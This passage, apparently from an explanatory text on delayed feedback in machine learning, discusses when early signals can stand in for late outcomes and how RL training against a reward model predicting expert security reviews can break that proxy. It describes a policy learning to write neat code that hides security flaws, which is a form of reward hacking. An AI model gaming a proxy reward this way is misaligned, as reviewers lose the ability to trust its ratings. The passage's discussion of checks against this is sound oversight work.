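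The same choice arises in recommender systems, for example when predicting from early reading whether a customer will finish a book. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (2018) shows that when early signals are informative, the delay adds to the learner's total loss instead of multiplying it. *Impatient Bandits* (2023) lists two conditions for using such signals as a proxy. The late outcome must not depend on the action once the proxy is known, and the relation between proxy and outcome must still hold when the proxy is in use.

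Training can break both conditions. Suppose a reward model predicts an expert's security review from a program's tests and style. A hidden flaw that affects neither would make the program fail the review without lowering its predicted rating. And if flawed programs used to look untidy, style stops predicting security once the policy learns to write every program neatly.

Both approaches are weakest on behaviour that appeared after the audit. With importance weights, a drop in the effective sample size usually gives the developer some warning. A reward model rates unfamiliar behaviour as readily as familiar behaviour, so the developer has to keep sending some of the current policy's rollouts to the slow reviewers to check whether its ratings still match the reviewers' verdicts. Old audits can help choose those rollouts. For example, the developer can give the current policy a prompt that led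 to a violation three weeks ago, and the new answers need no importance weights because the current policy produced them.
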